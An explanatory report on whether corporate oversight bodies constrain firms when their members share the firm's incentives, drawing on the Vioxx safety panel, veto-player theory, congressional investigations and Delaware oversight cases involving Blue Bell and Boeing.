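# Whether internal oversight bodies constrain firms when their members share the firm's incentives

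## What internal oversight bodies do, and how to tell whether they constrain

Companies set up internal bodies to check their own decisions. A board of directors supervises the chief executive, an audit committee watches the accounts, a safety committee looks for harm to customers or the public, and at some firms a product cannot ship until a named engineer or reviewer signs for it. The firm usually chooses these people and pays them, and many of them own its shares. Economists, legal scholars and political scientists have long disputed whether people in that position restrain the firm. The question now matters to artificial intelligence companies too, since some rely on such bodies to decide whether a system is safe to release.

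### The Vioxx safety panel

In January 1999 the drug maker Merck began a trial of its painkiller Vioxx, hoping to show that it was gentler on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. More than 8,000 patients took part, half on each drug. Merck appointed a five-member data and safety monitoring board, a panel of outside experts who review a trial's results as it runs and judge whether it should continue. NPR's *Timeline* (2007) reports that by November, 79 of some 4,000 Vioxx patients had suffered serious heart problems or died, against 41 on naproxen. By December the risk on Vioxx was twice as high as on naproxen. The panel voted to let the trial continue, but told Merck to draw up a plan for analysing the heart data before the trial ended.

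Merck resisted, wanting to wait and pool the data with other Vioxx studies. The panel's chair, the Boston rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, pushed for an immediate analysis. In February 2000 the two sides agreed to analyze heart problems reported by 10 February, at least a month before the last patient left the study. Three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients missed that cutoff, and the published paper left them out. Also in February 2000, Weinblatt disclosed that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock, and he agreed to consult for Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

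Weinblatt denied any influence. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on the blog Health Care Renewal, reproduces his written replies to NPR, in which he said that he had used his independent medical judgment and that the panel had finished its task before he joined Merck's advisory board. The panel defended itself by saying it could not tell whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them, as low-dose aspirin does. In a letter responding to the medical journal article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer called the panel a "fitting line-up" for a study of stomach problems. He added that the article, which had questioned the chair's independence, was written by paid consultants to lawyers suing Merck.

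None of this shows whether the shares or the contract changed anything, because five people with no stake in Merck might have read the same ambiguous numbers the same way.

### Kinds of body and their powers

In this report, an oversight body is any board, committee, trust or review unit within or attached to a firm whose job is to check the firm's decisions. The board sits at the top. Shareholders elect it, and it hires and can dismiss the chief executive. It does much of its work in committees. The New York Stock Exchange requires most listed companies to have a committee to nominate directors, another to set executive pay, and an audit committee to help oversee the financial statements, legal compliance and the outside auditor. The exchange does not require a safety committee, so a firm that wants one writes its own rules for it. An approval gate is a point at which a product or decision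 cannot proceed until a named person or body approves it.

These bodies' powers vary more than their names suggest. Some have only a right to be informed. The audit committee, for example, must obtain a report from the outside auditor at least once a year on the auditor's quality controls and its relationships with the company. Others can advise. The statistician David DeMets, interviewed in NPR's *Q&A* (2006), explained that a trial safety board can recommend that a trial continue, change or stop. Whoever runs the trial still makes the decision.

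An oversight body's strongest power is to refuse. In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is required to change the status quo. The pay committee is a veto player over the chief executive's pay. Under the exchange's rules, the committee determines that pay, alone or with the other independent directors, and they can reject a raise. For other executives, the committee need only make recommendations to the board.

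Whether an oversight body constrains a firm also depends heavily on the default, meaning what happens if the body does nothing. If a release needs a committee's approval, a committee that is busy, divided or short of information delays it without having to act. If the release goes ahead unless the committee objects, the committee has to gather its evidence and settle its internal disagreements before the release date. In the Vioxx trial, the default favoured Merck because patients kept taking the drug while the two sides argued about the analysis.

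### What formal independence requires

The usual safeguard against captive overseers is a rule about who may serve. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the exchange proposed new standards for its listed companies. The aim was to help restore investor confidence, according to the notice of the proposal from the SEC, the federal regulator of US securities markets. Most listed companies must now have a majority of independent directors, but companies in which one holder controls more than half the votes are exempt.

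Formal independence means passing the exchange's test, which has two parts. The board must itself determine that the director has no "material relationship" with the company. And whatever the board thinks, a director fails if any of these holds:

- The director worked for the company within the last three years, or a close relative was an executive officer there in that time.
- The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of the last three years. Director and committee fees do not count towards this, and neither do pensions for past work.
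- The director or a close relative has certain current or recent ties to the company's auditor.
- The director or a close relative is, or was within three years, an executive at another firm while one of the company's present executives sat on that firm's pay committee.
- The director works for a business (or a close relative is an executive of one) whose payments to or from the company exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue in any of the last three years.

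Members of the audit committee face a further test under federal law.

The list of disqualifying ties has gaps. It leaves out the director's own fees, however large they are. Donations to a charity that the director runs do not count as payments, though the company must disclose large ones. The list also omits friendship, which matters only if the board, made up of the director's colleagues, decides it is material. Owning stock, even a significant amount, does not by itself disqualify a director.

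The exchange does not rule out a director as independent just for owning many shares, because its concern is independence from management. A director with a large holding has a strong reason to stop a chief executive from wasting shareholders' money. The holding gives the director much less reason to protect patients in a drug trial, whose interests may conflict with those of both managers and shareholders. Passing the exchange's test is therefore weak evidence that members of a safety committee will stand up to both groups.

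Weinblatt's case shows how much the two can differ. He was not a Merck director, and these standards came later. But his consulting contract was worth $60,000 in total, half the yearly limit, and his shares would not have disqualified him. On those two ties he would have met every numerical limit, and only the board's own judgment of what was material could have ruled him out.

### How members come to share the firm's incentives

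A shared incentive is any way in which a member gains when the firm gets what it wants. The main ones are these:

- Salary. A reviewer on the payroll depends on the firm for a living, and the manager who wants the approval may also have a say in the reviewer's promotion.
- Fees for board service, consulting or talks. People forget these. Another member of the Vioxx panel, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while he served, then checked his records and found that he had given talks for its speakers bureau in the summer of 1999.
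- Equity. Shares gain when a launch goes well. They also lose when a product hurts people, and Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle Vioxx lawsuits, so the direction of the pull depends partly on how long the member expects to hold them.
- Reappointment. Whoever fills a seat can decline to fill it with the same person next time. Researchers on boards track co-option, the share of directors appointed after the current chief executive took office, for this reason.
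- Future business. This is hard to police because it may not exist yet when the member votes. Weinblatt filled in his disclosure form on 7 February 2000 and agreed to the consulting contract on 15 February.
- Friendship and conviction. DeMets counts intellectual conflicts alongside financial ones. An expert who has spent years arguing that a kind of treatment works would like it to work.

DeMets also warned against trying to remove all conflicts of interest. People who know enough to judge a trial are usually doing sponsor-funded research in the same field, so excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of their expertise.

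### What it means to constrain, and why refusals are a bad measure

An oversight body constrains a firm when it makes the firm decide differently than the firm would have alone. The change need not be for the better, so a committee that blocks a safe and useful medicine has constrained its firm. A careful, honest committee may constrain nothing if the firm would have been just as careful without it.

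Counting how often an oversight body says no is an unreliable way to measure whether it constrains the firm. Political scientists had the same problem when they counted the American president's vetoes of legislation. Charles Cameron explains in *The Presidential Veto* that Congress may change a bill in advance to avoid a veto, so the power can shape laws "even absent any vetoes". If the president likes the bill anyway, the veto power is irrelevant. Neither case produces a veto, so a count can't distinguish them.

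The standard model of an approval gate is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a firm wants to launch a product after 2 more months of testing and needs an overseer's approval. If she refuses, the launch waits 10 months for the next review. She has an ideal length of testing and dislikes exceeding it as much as falling short by the same amount, so she accepts any proposal at least as close to her ideal as the 10-month wait.

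If an overseer's ideal is 8 months and refusing the firm's proposal would result in 10, she accepts anything from 6 to 10 months. The firm knows this, so it proposes 6. An overseer whose ideal is 5 months would accept even the firm's favourite plan, 2 months, because it is 3 months from his ideal and refusing would leave him 5 months away. The firm therefore proposes 2.

Neither overseer ever refused a proposal, but the one with the ideal of 8 made the firm test for four extra months. The other changed nothing, although he too wanted more testing than the firm did, because he disliked the default more than he disliked the proposal. A shared incentive can weaken oversight in this way, since a member whose shares will fall if the launch slips has one more reason to dislike waiting.

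In the model, the overseer refuses a plan when the firm misjudges what she will accept. If the firm proposes 4 months, thinking the stricter overseer will settle for that, she refuses and the firm comes back with 6. Cameron's account of actual presidential vetoes is similar. They require a disagreement and some uncertainty, typically about what the president will accept. So a run of refusals may mean that the overseer is strict, or only that the firm has not yet learned what she will accept.

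Even real refusals vary greatly in importance. Grover Cleveland issued 304 vetoes in his first term as president, most of them denying benefits to individual veterans who did not qualify. Cameron judges that even together they mattered little. A safety committee could likewise accumulate many minor refusals by sending back paperwork. Some refusals are also staged. Congress sometimes sends the president a bill it expects him to veto so that voters will blame him, and a firm could similarly propose a plan it never meant to carry out so that its committee would look powerful for rejecting it.

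### Better signs

Changes to proposals are more informative, if someone kept the drafts. Cameron describes comparing successive versions of a vetoed bill to see whether it moved towards the president's position, and looking for compromise after a veto threat. By this measure, the Vioxx panel constrained Merck a little. Merck wanted to wait and pool the heart data, but the panel obtained a separate analysis of this trial. However, the trial stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and the editors of the journal that published it later said this had skewed the results. The panel also asked for no change on the larger decision of whether to keep giving patients the drug. Changes between drafts can mislead too, because a firm that expects to bargain can ask for more than it wants in its first draft.

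Delay is another sign that an oversight body constrains a firm, since a firm in a hurry does not usually choose to wait. If a launch slips while a committee waits for a test, the firm has at least lost time. But the delay does not show that the test affected the decision, because a slow committee can hold up a launch without changing anything else.

Both signs depend on honest records. A Merck employee attended all of the Vioxx panel's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Merck's lawyers say her presence did not stifle discussion, but an outsider checking this claim would have to start with her minutes.

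Cameron points out that no American president has lacked the veto, so nobody can compare presidents with and without it. Boards pose the same problem because every listed company has one. Changes to the rules about who sits on boards partly solve this, because they have not applied to every firm at once. Newly listed companies have a year to reach an independent majority, and controlled companies are exempt, so researchers can compare firms that had to change with firms that did not. The comparison is imperfect because firms choose when to list and who controls them. More generally, a board's make-up is endogenous, meaning that it is partly a result of the firm's own performance and bargaining. This makes cause and effect hard to separate.

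The most direct way to tell whether an oversight body constrains a firm is to give the same decision to people with nothing at stake. In February 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration published the complete data from the Vioxx trial, and that August three cardiologists, Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, published their own analysis. It cast serious doubt on the innocent explanation that the panel had been unable to rule out, that naproxen protects the heart. But the cardiologists had the finished data, while the panel had seen only early counts, so their analysis is better evidence that the panel's doubt was misplaced than that a panel without conflicts would have stopped the trial. Comparing panels has similar problems. The safety panel of the 2004 trial did stop its study, but that trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so the panel did not have to consider whether the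 comparison treatment protected the heart.

### The question and four answers

The question is whether a body changes what its firm does when the body's own members gain from the firm getting its way, and if it sometimes does, what makes the difference. Four views compete:

- A check binds only when the checker gains by objecting. On this view the Vioxx panel behaved as one would expect, and better people in the same seats would have done much the same.
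- Reputation and legal duty are incentive enough. Experts and directors have names to protect and courts to fear, and a modest holding of shares is small beside either.
- Overseers close to the firm oversee it better, because they know where to look and managers tell them things.
- Overseers who oppose the firm are overruled or removed. If so, the independence of the members matters less than who can dismiss them and what happens after they say no.

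## The view that a check binds only when the checker gains by objecting

The idea that people check power only when they gain by doing so is older than the modern company. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison discussed how the proposed American constitution could keep each branch of government within its limits. He wrote that rules imposed from outside had proved inadequate, so the people in each branch needed both the legal means to resist the others and "personal motives" for doing so. "Ambition," he wrote, "must be made to counteract ambition." For example, a senator who wants to be powerful will defend the Senate's powers because his own depend on them.

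Madison also argued that control over appointments and pay would undermine this motive. The members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another. They should not depend on another branch for their pay, because their independence in everything else would then be "merely nominal". A safety committee fails both tests if the chief executive suggested its members and the firm sets their fees.

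Madison made an exception for judges, accepting that the other branches might help choose them, because judges need unusual qualifications and a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever granted it. On this reasoning, a firm could safely pick its own overseers if it could not remove them afterwards. Company directors rarely have that protection, since most come up for re-election every year or every three years. Madison thought that setting rival interests against each other worked in private affairs as well as public ones, so applying his argument to firms doesn't stretch it much.

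### Veto players and absorption

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed part of this argument into a theory of veto players. In *Veto Players* (2002), he explained that counting them can mislead because some do not make change any harder.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, called a new veto player "absorbed" if its preferences lie among those of the existing ones, in which case the same changes can pass as before. "Among" means that any move away from the new player's favourite outcome would make at least one existing veto player worse off. When the disagreement is about a single quantity, the new player's ideal must lie between the two most extreme existing ideals.

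His example is the French president, whose signature the government needs for ordinances, a kind of decree. When the president belongs to the same majority as the government and parliament, the signature is a formality, because he wants roughly what they want. It matters when he comes from the other side, as when François Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign a right-wing majority's ordinances in the 1980s. The president's legal power is the same in both situations, and only his preferences differ.

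Suppose, for contradiction, that the new player lies among the existing players but still blocks something. Then all the existing players prefer some proposal to the status quo, while the new player likes it less than the status quo. The existing players are therefore all on the proposal's side of the point halfway between it and the status quo, and the new player is on the other side. This means the new player can't lie among them. With several issues at stake, the halfway point becomes a line or a plane, and the argument is the same.

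### A worked example

Suppose a firm's management wants to release a new product to 10 million customers. The lead investor, whose consent the firm needs, would prefer 6 million. As in the earlier example of product testing, each accepts any proposal at least as close to their ideal as the default, which here is no release, or 0 customers.

The investor therefore accepts anything up to 12 million, which is as far above 6 million as 0 is below it. Management proposes 10 million and gets it. We can add an overseer with a veto and consider different things she might want.

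| Overseer's ideal (millions) | Most she will accept | Most that all three will accept | Management proposes and gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | – | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| 5.5 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The overseer's ideal release, 8, lies between management's and the investor's, so her veto adds no constraint beyond theirs, even though she would have preferred a smaller release than management.

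The overseer at 5.5 is outside their range, so they do not absorb her. She rules out releases between 11 and 12 million, but management never wanted one that large and still gets 10, even though she thinks the right release is 45% smaller. So an overseer must escape absorption for her veto to matter, but that is not enough, at least when one side writes the proposals. In this example, an overseer changes the result only if her ideal is below 5, half of what management wants.

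The overseer at 3 cuts the release to 6 million, which is a large change, but she gains nothing from it because 6 is exactly as far from her ideal as no release at all. Management gets the whole benefit of the deal. Tsebelis calls the player who writes a take-it-or-leave-it offer the agenda setter. If the overseer at 3 held that position, she would propose 3, and the others would accept, since both prefer a small release to none. With the same people and the same vetoes, changing who drafts the plan would cut the release from 6 million to 3 million.

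Tsebelis quotes the Roman historian Livy on the tribunes, who could block measures on behalf of the common people. Livy wrote that they would never have an equal share in government while "they had only the right of protesting by their veto". Many corporate committees are in the same position, because managers draft the launch plan and bring it to the meeting.

A committee's voting rule also matters. Suppose three of its five members have an ideal of 8 and two have an ideal of 3. If a majority decides, the three approve the release of 10 million, as a single overseer with an ideal of 8 would. If approval must be unanimous, either of the two strict members can veto it, and the release falls to 6 million. Tsebelis gives the political example of the Single European Act of 1987, which replaced unanimity with weighted majorities among European governments for many decisions. Hundreds of laws followed,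 and the countries completed their single market within five years.

### A veto protects only the default

In a footnote, Tsebelis says that a more exact account would refer to the default outcome instead of the status quo. The two are usually the same, but in firms they often differ.

Take the overseer who wants 3 million customers, and keep everything else as before:

- If the default is no release, she has to accept up to 6 million.
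- If a trial already covers 4 million customers and continues unless everyone agrees to change it, she rejects every expansion. The release stays at 4.
- If the firm has already released the product to 10 million and needs her agreement only for changes, management has no reason to propose any. The release stays at 10, and her veto is worthless to her.

Giving an overseer a veto after a launch is very different from giving her one before it, so firms that dislike a check have more reason to move it than to abolish it. Similarly, when Mitterrand refused to sign the French majority's measures, it put them to parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. His refusal mainly delayed them.

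### The objector's sum

In Tsebelis's model, an overseer who prefers the default to the proposal can reject the proposal at no personal loss. Real overseers may lose something by refusing, and the simplest way to see how much is to add up the losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seat on an oversight body pays $300,000 a year and the member expects to hold it for four more years. She thinks objecting to the chief executive's favourite project would add 40 percentage points to her risk of losing the seat immediately. Her expected loss from objecting is 0.4 × 4 × $300,000, or $480,000. Her reasons to object are her fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation if the project does harm, and her wish to see the right thing done. If these are worth less than $480,000 to her in total, this view predicts that she will approve the project.

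Small changes in her circumstances greatly change what an objection costs her. The same objection costs $120,000 in the last year of her term, and nothing if she has the kind of permanent post that Madison wanted for judges. If she could earn $200,000 a year elsewhere for the same hours, she loses only the difference in pay, and the cost over four years falls to $160,000. On this account, wealthy people with other offers need a smaller reward to stay honest than people for whom the seat is the best job they'll ever have.

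Voting in a group weakens the incentive to object. If a member bears the risk whenever she objects, but her vote has only a one in ten chance of deciding the outcome, stopping the project must be worth $4.8 million to her before she gains by objecting. Five members who would each have refused alone might therefore approve the project as a group.

Shares change what the overseer wants, while fees change what she stands to lose by acting on it. Suppose the overseer who prefers a release to 3 million customers receives a block of stock and comes to think that 6 million would be about right. She now agrees with the lead investor, so her veto adds no constraint beyond those of the two existing players. The release goes from 6 million customers back to 10 million, without anyone threatening her or even raising the subject.

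### Directors and executive pay

The best-known application of this reasoning to companies is to chief executives' pay. Pay should be an easy case for oversight because the pay committee has a real veto and its members must pass an independence test. In the conventional account, directors bargain with the chief executive at arm's length on behalf of shareholders.

In *Pay without Performance* (2004), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued that directors' own interests mostly favor generous executive pay, a view they call the managerial power approach. Directors want to keep their seats. Shareholders almost always elect the company's own candidates, and the chief executive influences who those candidates are. A director known for haggling over pay may also get fewer invitations from other boards. Chief executives can steer business to a director's firm or donations to a director's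 charity. Directors may also feel loyal to a colleague, especially one who helped bring them onto the board. A director who owns a tiny fraction of the company bears only that fraction of the cost of overpaying an executive, and so has little financial reason to object.

Bebchuk and Fried argued that outrage limits how much executives can take. If pay looks bad enough to investors and the press, directors suffer embarrassment and perhaps a challenge to their seats. The theory therefore predicts that boards will favour forms of pay that outsiders find hard to see or add up, such as generous pensions and deferred compensation, even when plain salary would be more efficient.

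Some evidence is consistent with this view. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001) found that executives' pay rose with gains they had done nothing to produce, such as the increase in an oil company's profits when the price of crude goes up. The effect was weaker where a large shareholder sat on the board, as one would expect if people with a lot of money at stake bargain harder. The evidence isn't conclusive, because oil executives' offers from rival firms probably also rise with the oil price.

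The main rival explanation is the market for talent. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008) argued that the sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 could be explained entirely by a sixfold rise in the market value of large companies, since a slightly better manager is worth more at a bigger firm. If they are right, the general level of pay is weak evidence that directors are captive, and Bebchuk and Fried would have to rely on the form of pay and on differences between firms with stronger and weaker boards.

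### Parties and the separation of powers

Madison's own example is a better test, because American government has kept the same formal checks for more than two centuries while the motives of the people operating them have changed. The framers did not expect organised parties. Once parties existed, a member of Congress from the president's party could gain more from the president's success than from defending Congress.

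The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes drew this conclusion about the branches of government in their article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006). The article challenged an orthodoxy that, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, "junior high school students can recite". Levinson and Pildes argued that the branches compete when different parties hold them, and that much of the competition disappears when one party holds them all, even though their formal powers stay the same. In this report's terms, party is a shared incentive, and unified government resembles a firm whose overseers own the same stock as its managers.

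If a check binds only when the checker gains by objecting, Congress should investigate presidents more under divided government, when the opposing party controls at least one chamber. Political scientists have disagreed about whether it does. David Mayhew counted major investigations of alleged executive misconduct after 1946 and found them about equally common under unified and divided government. His count gave a one-day investigation the same weight as one that lasted months. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) extended his data and also measured how extensive each investigation was. They found that investigative activity rose sharply under divided government, especially when the majority party in Congress was united.

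Kriner (2009), in *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?*, counts the days of congressional hearings critical of how George W. Bush's administration ran the Iraq War. Between the invasion in March 2003 and the end of 2006, when Republicans controlled Congress, committees held about 50 such days, almost a tenth of them informal sessions that Democrats organised themselves. After Democrats took control in January 2007, committees exceeded that total in 15 months, and the average rose from just over one day a month to about four times that.

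The war was also going badly by 2007, which could explain some of the rise. But when Kriner controlled for American casualties, major events in Iraq and the number of days Congress sat, divided government was still associated with roughly twice as many days of critical hearings. Party control also seems to have affected what Congress investigated. The poor treatment of wounded soldiers at the Walter Reed army hospital had gone on for some time before the new majority investigated it. One of the few earlier hearings to mention the hospital had included praise for the military's care of soldiers returning to civilian life.

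This evidence covers only one war and one change of control, and voters had changed control partly because of the war. Kriner and Eric Schickler, writing for the political science site Good Authority, describe a count of every congressional investigation of the executive from 1898 to 2014, nearly 12,000 days of hearings. Congress investigated more under divided government, and the gap was widest when the parties disagreed most. Between 1937 and 1980, when conservative Southern Democrats often sided with Republicans, committee chairmen regularly investigated presidents of their own party. J. William Fulbright, a Democrat, held hostile hearings on Lyndon Johnson's war in Vietnam. Democrats in that period disagreed on parts of their programme, and those disagreements mattered more than the shared party label.

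According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), David Parker and Matthew Dull found that congressional investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government between 1947 and 2004, but only in the House.

The strongest causal evidence comes from a change in who chose the checkers. State legislatures picked most US senators until the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913 gave that choice to voters. House elections did not change, so Lowande and Peck used the House as a comparison in *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*. They found that the amendment sharply increased the Senate's tendency to investigate during divided government. General trends, such as the growth of the federal bureaucracy, should have affected both chambers. Senators confronted presidents more once voters could reward them for it.

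MacDonald and McGrath (2016) showed that oversight also surges when unified government returns, because the new majority examines decisions made under the previous president. This broadly fits the theory, since the majority gains by embarrassing a departed opponent. It suggests that a board might scrutinize a past chief executive's projects while approving the present one's with little question.

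The other complication is more serious, because more investigation does not necessarily mean more restraint. Paul Light studied the 100 most significant investigations of executive failures between 1945 and 2012. He concludes (Brookings, 2016) that divided government neither spoils investigations nor guarantees that they have an effect, and that other factors better predict their quality and impact. Elinson, in *The Merits of Faction*, doubts that opposition majorities have restrained presidents as the theory predicts. In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023), Elinson adds that fights within parties matter more than scholars like Levinson and Pildes allow.

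Congressional committees can't order a president to do anything, so hearings work mostly by changing public opinion. The evidence on divided government therefore supports half of the view quite well, namely that people with a reason to object do so more. Whether their objections change decisions depends on what powers they have.

### Why veto players often stay quiet

People who hold vetoes rarely use them, which is puzzling if vetoes are so valuable. König and Junge (2010) take up this puzzle in their chapter *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* Some of this restraint is consistent with the theory, since a veto can work without being used and an overseer who has come to share the firm's interests has nothing she wants to refuse.

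Overseers who dislike a plan more than the default but approve it anyway are harder to account for. Tsebelis excludes cases in which a player gets a specific payoff for agreeing, such as a promise of getting its way on another issue, because enough such trades make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. This is reasonable for comparing parliaments, but it removes the central problem for company committees, where fees, consulting contracts and reappointment are such payoffs and the firm that wants the approval hands them out. An analysis of these committees also has to count what an overseer personally gains and loses by objecting, because Tsebelis's geometry alone will overstate how often a strict overseer constrains the firm.

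Madison similarly feared that a president with an absolute veto might lack the "requisite firmness" to use it on ordinary occasions. He did not think that the power to object and a different opinion were enough to make a check work.

Another problem with veto player theory is that researchers can nearly always construct an explanation that fits it, as Ganghof (2003) argued in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*. They can't observe preferences directly and often infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. They can also redefine who the players are. In Ganghof's example, a British government that should have faced no other veto player made significant concessions on pension reform, and Giuliano Bonoli accounted for them by splitting the government into separate players.

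The claim that a check binds only when the checker gains by objecting can be made to fit any outcome. If a committee approves, its members had too much to lose by objecting, and if it refuses, they must have wanted a reputation for courage. A fair test has to identify the gains and losses before anyone votes. Studies of Congress do this, because it is known in advance which party holds which office, and so does a study that compares committees whose members have different pay or terms. An account of a single panel written after its decision usually doesn't.

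### Whether an overseer should want the firm to fail

This view implies that overseers should profit from objecting, but someone paid to object will object to good plans as well. Madison worried about this result, writing that on extraordinary occasions an absolute veto "might be perfidiously abused".

In "Partisanship and the Effectiveness of Oversight" (2010), Justin Fox and Richard Van Weelden modelled an overseer who cares about seeming competent and may also have a partisan interest in how the executive looks. They found that a partisan overseer sometimes serves the public better than a neutral one.

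In an invented example, a firm makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound and 20 harmful. The overseer gets warnings about 15 of the harmful ones and 20 of the sound ones. A proposal that triggers a warning is therefore still more likely to be sound than harmful. If people judge her by how often she turns out to be right, she does best by ignoring the warnings and approving everything, including all 20 harmful proposals.

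An overseer with a modest interest in blocking would act on the warnings, letting through only 5 harmful proposals but stopping 20 sound ones. Whether this is better than approving everything, as the neutral overseer does, depends on how much damage each mistake does. If both mistakes are equally damaging, approving everything does 20 units of damage and heeding the warnings does 25, so the neutral overseer is preferable. If approving a harmful proposal does three times as much damage as blocking a sound one, the totals are 60 and 35, and the partisan overseer is much better. An overseer whose interest in blocking is so strong that she rejects everything does 80 units of damage in either case, which is worse than having no overseer.

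The case for a hostile overseer is strongest where approving something harmful does far more damage than delaying something useful, and where warnings are too weak to persuade a neutral overseer. Drug trials and aircraft may meet both conditions, but a decision about a chief executive's bonus probably doesn't. Even where both conditions hold, the hostility has to be mild enough that evidence can still change the overseer's mind.

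## The view that reputation and legal duty are incentive enough

Overseers may not need a reward for objecting if letting a failure through would harm them enough. Economists have made this argument about directors' reputations, and lawyers make a similar one about legal liability. If they are right, a director who draws fees from the firm and owns some of its shares still has good reason to stop a bad decision.

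### Directors and their reputations

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen asked how large companies survive when their managers own little of them. They answered that successful companies split each decision between two groups. Managers propose and carry out a plan, while others approve it beforehand and judge the results. The board heads this second group.

The split fails if the outside directors, those who don't work for the company, collude with its managers. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen thought reputation would prevent this. Most outside directors have their main careers elsewhere, usually running other organisations. A board seat lets them show potential employers that they are good at controlling decisions. If the company's controls break down so badly that an outsider takes it over, the directors' value to other employers falls. Fama had argued earlier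 that the job market disciplines both managers and outside directors by raising or lowering the price of their services as their records become known.

Fama and Jensen added that the signal is credible when the company pays outside directors little. Someone who serves for a token fee loses little if the chief executive drops her, but she may lose a lot if the company collapses while she is on the board. High fees therefore weaken the argument. Protection from takeovers also weakens it, because Fama and Jensen treated takeovers as the last resort when a board fails. Private companies, and those whose founder holds most of the votes, are not exposed to hostile takeovers.

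### Adding reputation to the objector's sum

In the earlier example, objecting cost a director an expected $480,000 because it raised her risk of losing a $1.2 million seat by 40 percentage points. Suppose her seats on other boards are worth another $2 million to her, and she will lose them all if she approves the project and it ends in scandal. Objecting protects those seats, so its expected benefit is the chance of a scandal times $2 million.

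If the chance is 5%, this adds $100,000 to the expected value of objecting, which still leaves her $380,000 worse off if she objects. At 30%, this adds $600,000, and objecting leaves her $120,000 better off. She breaks even at 24%.

So reputation gives a director good reason to prevent likely disasters but little reason to prevent unlikely ones, however terrible. A 1% chance that a product kills thousands of people adds only $20,000 to her expected loss, because she can't lose more than her board seats are worth.

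The example also assumes that objecting protects her from the scandal. If her colleagues outvote her and nobody outside knows she objected, she shares the blame. With a 30% chance of scandal and a one in ten chance that her vote decides the matter, objecting is then worth only $60,000 to her. If her objection is public, she may get most of the $600,000 benefit even when she loses the vote.

### What shareholders must prove in Delaware

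Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the main legal standard for directors. Shareholders of these companies can sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Claims that directors failed to oversee the company are known as Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge in that case, Chancellor Allen, who called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

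The difficulty comes from two requirements, which Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explains in detail:

- The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone. Shareholders who want to bypass it must show that asking would be futile, for instance because most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. They need specific facts to show this, and often get them by demanding the company's internal records.
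- The directors must have acted in bad faith. Either they set up no system for learning about dangers, or they had one and consciously ignored it or its warnings. Even gross negligence isn't enough. They must have known that they were neglecting their duty.

Bad faith matters because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and the courts count a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyal.

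For years these claims almost always failed at the first stage. That changed with a case about Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit to proceed in 2019. The court held that a board must at least make a good-faith effort to oversee such a central risk.

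### Who pays when a claim succeeds

Boeing's shareholders used that precedent after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that the board had no system for hearing about aircraft safety and then failed to treat the first crash as a warning. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the claim against the directors. She had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so she did not find anyone liable. The parties agreed to settle a month later for $237.5 million, then the largest recovery on a Caremark claim in Delaware.

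The transcript of the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) shows that liability insurers covered the whole settlement, so Boeing's directors paid none of it themselves. Boeing had put the cost of grounding its planes at more than $20 billion, and the settlement recovered about 1% of that.

Two shareholders objected to the settlement, partly because they wanted the directors to contribute personally. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, told the court that the insurers would not have funded a settlement if the plaintiffs had insisted on even a symbolic payment from a director. Zurn accepted the deal, reasoning that the directors had not been found liable and that the insurers' money and Boeing's promised reforms were worth more than an admission of guilt. Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation or safety expertise, separate the jobs of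 chief executive and board chair, and send its board regular safety reports.

Those reforms later helped the directors in court. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not replaced them. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules in an audit. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

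The shareholders based their complaint on the reports that the directors received at these meetings, arguing that the reports were full of warnings. Zurn thought they mostly showed that the system was working. Yim, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the board had heard for years about employees wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. Management's efforts to stop this had not produced meaningful improvement, but the court still considered Boeing "extremely attentive to the issue".

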